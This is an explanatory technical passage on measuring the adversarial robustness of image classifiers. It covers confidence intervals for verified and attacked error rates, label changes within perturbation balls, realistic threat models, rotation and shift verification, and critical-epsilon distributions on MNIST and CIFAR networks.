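Hoeffding's inequality gives unnecessarily wide intervals when the error is close to 0 or 100 percent. It widens AD-CERT's MNIST bracket at ε = 0.1 from 1.45–1.47 percent to 0.09–2.83 percent, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 1.2–1.7 percent.

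Rankings are also less certain for the population than for the test set. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, AD-CERT's student is provably more robust than its teacher by at least 15 test images in 10,000. But if there are 200 images on which exactly one of the two networks is robust, the difference would typically vary by about 14 images from one test set to another, so a lead of 15 could easily be luck.

The interval assumes that the network does not depend on the test images. If a designer tries many networks on the same images and reports the best, its result is probably partly luck. For k networks chosen in advance, replacing ln 40 with ln(40k) gives intervals that all hold at once with 95 percent confidence. With 100 networks and 10,000 images, t rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points. This correction is not enough if designers create new networks after seeing earlier results on the same images, which is hard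 to avoid with a public test set such as CIFAR-10's. It also doesn't help if the images in use come from a different population, such as another camera's.

Sampling matters most for slow verifiers, because evaluators often run them on only part of a test set. In the 2026 verification competition, the time limits for all problems in a benchmark can total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues point out that this leaves 3.6 minutes per image for 100 images. Even if those 100 images are chosen at random, sampling widens the bracket by 13.6 points at each end.

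One partial remedy is to use different numbers of images for the two ends. Attacks take little enough compute to run on all 10,000 images, so the lower end needs an allowance of only 1.4 points. If the verifier runs on a random 100 of them, the upper end needs an allowance of 13.6 points. With these allowances, each end fails with probability at most 2.5 percent, so the whole interval still has 95 percent confidence.

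### When the correct label changes

Adversarial test error relies on the original image's label, so it makes sense only if the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions of adversarial error by whether they compare the network's answer on the changed input with its answer on the original input (as in Bastani and colleagues' adversarial frequency), the original input's label, or the changed input's correct label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use parity functions to show how much the choice of definition can matter.

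In a small example, each input has three bits, all eight inputs are equally likely, and the correct label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of ones. The adversary may flip one bit, which always changes the correct label. Network A labels every input correctly, and network B always outputs "even".

| The network fails if its answer on the changed input differs from | Error of A | Error of B |
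|---|---|---|
| its answer on the original input | 100% | 0% |
| the original label (the standard definition) | 100% | 50% |
| the changed input's correct label | 0% | 100% |

Under the standard definition, a network that is always right gets the worst possible score, and one that ignores its input does better. Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues therefore prefer the definition in the last row. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts only changes that do not alter the correct label, which gives 0 percent for A and 50 percent for B.

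The standard definition remains in use because it needs only one label per test image. The definition in the last row needs the correct label of every image in the perturbation set, and nobody has a formula for "still looks like a 3" that a verifier could use. The two definitions agree if the correct label never changes within the set. If it does change, the bracket can be too low, because a certificate may cover images for which the certified label is wrong, or too high, because an attack may count as a success when the network classified the altered image correctly.

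*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) produced misleading certificates on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide for changing the original within the radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. The table shows how often at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

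| Radius | Changed by the program | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published network came with a proof that its adversarial test error at ε = 0.4 was at most 13 percent. On the program's 100 images, it kept the original label 96 percent of the time, as the proof would suggest, but agreed with people on only 63 percent. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12 percent. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for most of these images. Even allowing 19 points for sampling error with 50 images, the network and people must disagree somewhere within the radius for at least 69 percent of digits.

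Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the images that people relabelled at ε = 0.3, an undefended network matched the new label 33 percent of the time, while a network trained at that radius with Mądry and colleagues' method never did. The comparison used only about 20 images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend across networks trained at radii from 0 to 0.4.

Some attacks on CIFAR-10 images mislead people too, even at the standard radius of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that had 73.71 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three members of the team then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They were right on about 64 percent of them, 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. Assuming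 they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of those, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object. Leaving out these images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, and estimated human accuracy from 90.46 to 96.46 percent.

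Even when the attack produces an invalid image, the network may not be robust on the original, since another change within the radius might fool it and leave the label intact. The attack found valid errors on 1,902 of the 10,000 test images, so the study supports a lower bound of 19.02 percent if only label-preserving changes count, compared with 26.29 percent under the standard definition. The labels came from three members of the research team, which makes them weak evidence for the exact figure, though a 25-point drop is hard to explain as carelessness. The 90 percent figure for people doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network.

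Later work gives this finding some support. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images, each within 8/255 of the original, along with a short list of classes. Most of the audience saw a road in the image labelled "house" and a mountain in the one labelled "sea", which matched the network's predictions. This is weak evidence, because there were only two images and the audience had a short list of answers.

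Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked a smaller version of the same defence. Fort discovered a bug in their first attempt that let changes build up far beyond the radius. Their corrected attack stayed within 8/255 and still cut accuracy from 62 to 11 percent on 100 CIFAR-10 images. Some of the changes looked like features of the wrong class and others looked meaningless. Label changes probably explain only a small part of a drop that large.

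In everyday use, a new photograph comes without a label, so a certificate can show only that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues point out that a network can be confidently wrong about an image and still have a valid certificate that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the surrounding ball.

### Do real adversaries stay inside the ball?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice. People who stream a boxing match illegally crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock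 it down.

A limit on how much each pixel may change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible, but it can turn pixels along a sharp edge from black to white, a change of 1 on a scale where the usual limits are 0.03 to 0.3. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) shows that networks can also fail in the opposite way outside the ball, keeping their original answer after changes that make a picture unrecognisable.

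Adversarial test error is also defined for an adversary who starts from a random test image, but a real attacker can often choose the image and try again. If the error is 5 percent and the attacker has 100 independent images to choose from, there is a 99.4 percent chance that the model can be made to misclassify at least one.

The main argument for norm balls is their precision. The broadest definition of an adversarial example is any input that the network classifies incorrectly. Tramèr and colleagues explain that this definition is hard to work with because it requires knowing the correct label for every input. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change to an input and assume that its correct label stays the same. A verifier also needs a set of inputs that can be expressed as inequalities, and a norm ball is one of the simplest such sets.

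A better distance measure would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Then anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example, provided each class had one. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Any perturbation set simple enough for a verifier will therefore probably include some changes it shouldn't and omit others that matter.

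The criticism affects the two ends of the bracket differently. If a real adversary can make every change in the ball and others, the attack's lower bound still holds, but the verifier's upper bound does not. A network that fails at 8/255 also fails against this stronger adversary, but a certificate at 8/255 does not protect against someone who crops the image. If the adversary can make only some of the changes in the ball, for instance because a sticker affects only part of the picture, the upper bound still holds, but the lower bound may not.

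### Other perturbation sets

Verifiers can handle many sets other than a single ball. The competition's file format lets a problem combine several boxes, and Ladner and colleagues report that its 2026 version also allows nonlinear operations and conditions on several networks at once. The difficulty of verifying a set depends heavily on how many numbers describe the change.

Making a whole image brighter or darker adds one number, t, to every pixel. If no pixel leaves the valid range, a linear layer in front of the network can perform this addition, so the verifier has one input, t, instead of 784. Shifts by whole pixels are even easier to check. Moving a digit by up to two pixels in each direction gives 25 images, so running the network on all 25 gives an exact answer. If the adversary may also change every pixel by up to ε after the shift, the verifier has 25 balls to check instead of one.

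Rotation is harder because pixel values depend on the angle in a complicated way. Over a range of 20 degrees, a pixel near the edge of a stroke may take every value from black to white, so one box around all the rotated images would be far too large. The verifier can instead split the range into 200 steps of 0.1 degrees and put a box around the images in each step. Within one step, even a point 14 pixels from the centre moves only 0.024 pixels, so the boxes are small.

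The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts, each also cut into 200 steps, increases the number of boxes from 200 to 8 million. A moving camera has six parameters, three for its position and three for its direction, which would give 6.4 × 10¹³ boxes at 200 steps each. Branch and bound can reduce this number by splitting only where the bounds are loose. But how far an object moves in the picture also depends on its distance from the camera, which a single photograph doesn't record. Moving the camera may also reveal things that were hidden in the original. A proof about camera motion therefore needs a model of the scene, and may not hold for the real scene if that model is inaccurate.

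### What a single radius hides

Adversarial test error at one radius does not measure how close the robust images are to failing. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues propose instead measuring each correctly classified image's *critical ε*, the largest radius at which the network's answer is provably correct. This is in effect the distance to the nearest error, so one set of measurements covers every radius.

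Running a complete verifier at several radii in parallel can narrow down an image's critical ε. A proof of robustness at 0.05 also covers all smaller radii, and an adversarial example at 0.08 also works at all larger ones, so the search continues between 0.05 and 0.08. If the verifier runs out of time, the image's critical ε is known only to within a range, so the result is a bracket on adversarial test error at every radius.

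For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, the critical values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. With median M and spread s, the error among correctly classified images is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln \varepsilon - \ln M}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Two invented networks show how misleading one radius can be. Network P has a median of 0.05 and a spread of 0.715, and network Q has a median of 0.03 and a spread of 0.316.

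| Radius | Error of P | Error of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.04 | 38% | 82% |

The networks would look equally good if evaluated only at 0.02. But Q is much safer against smaller changes and much worse against larger ones, so the better choice depends on how large a change the user expects an adversary to make.

Bosman and colleagues also compared critical values across networks. An image that was easy to break on one network was usually easy to break on others, with some clear exceptions. The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, which suggests the results carry over to new images from the same source.

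A log-normal curve fitted to measurements of a few hundred images gives an estimate of the error at any radius, but passing a statistical test does not prove that the curve is right, especially for the rare images that fail at very small radii. Most of the networks that Bosman and colleagues trained for robustness did not fit a log-normal distribution. For some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, complete verification took so long that the team could not measure the distribution precisely.
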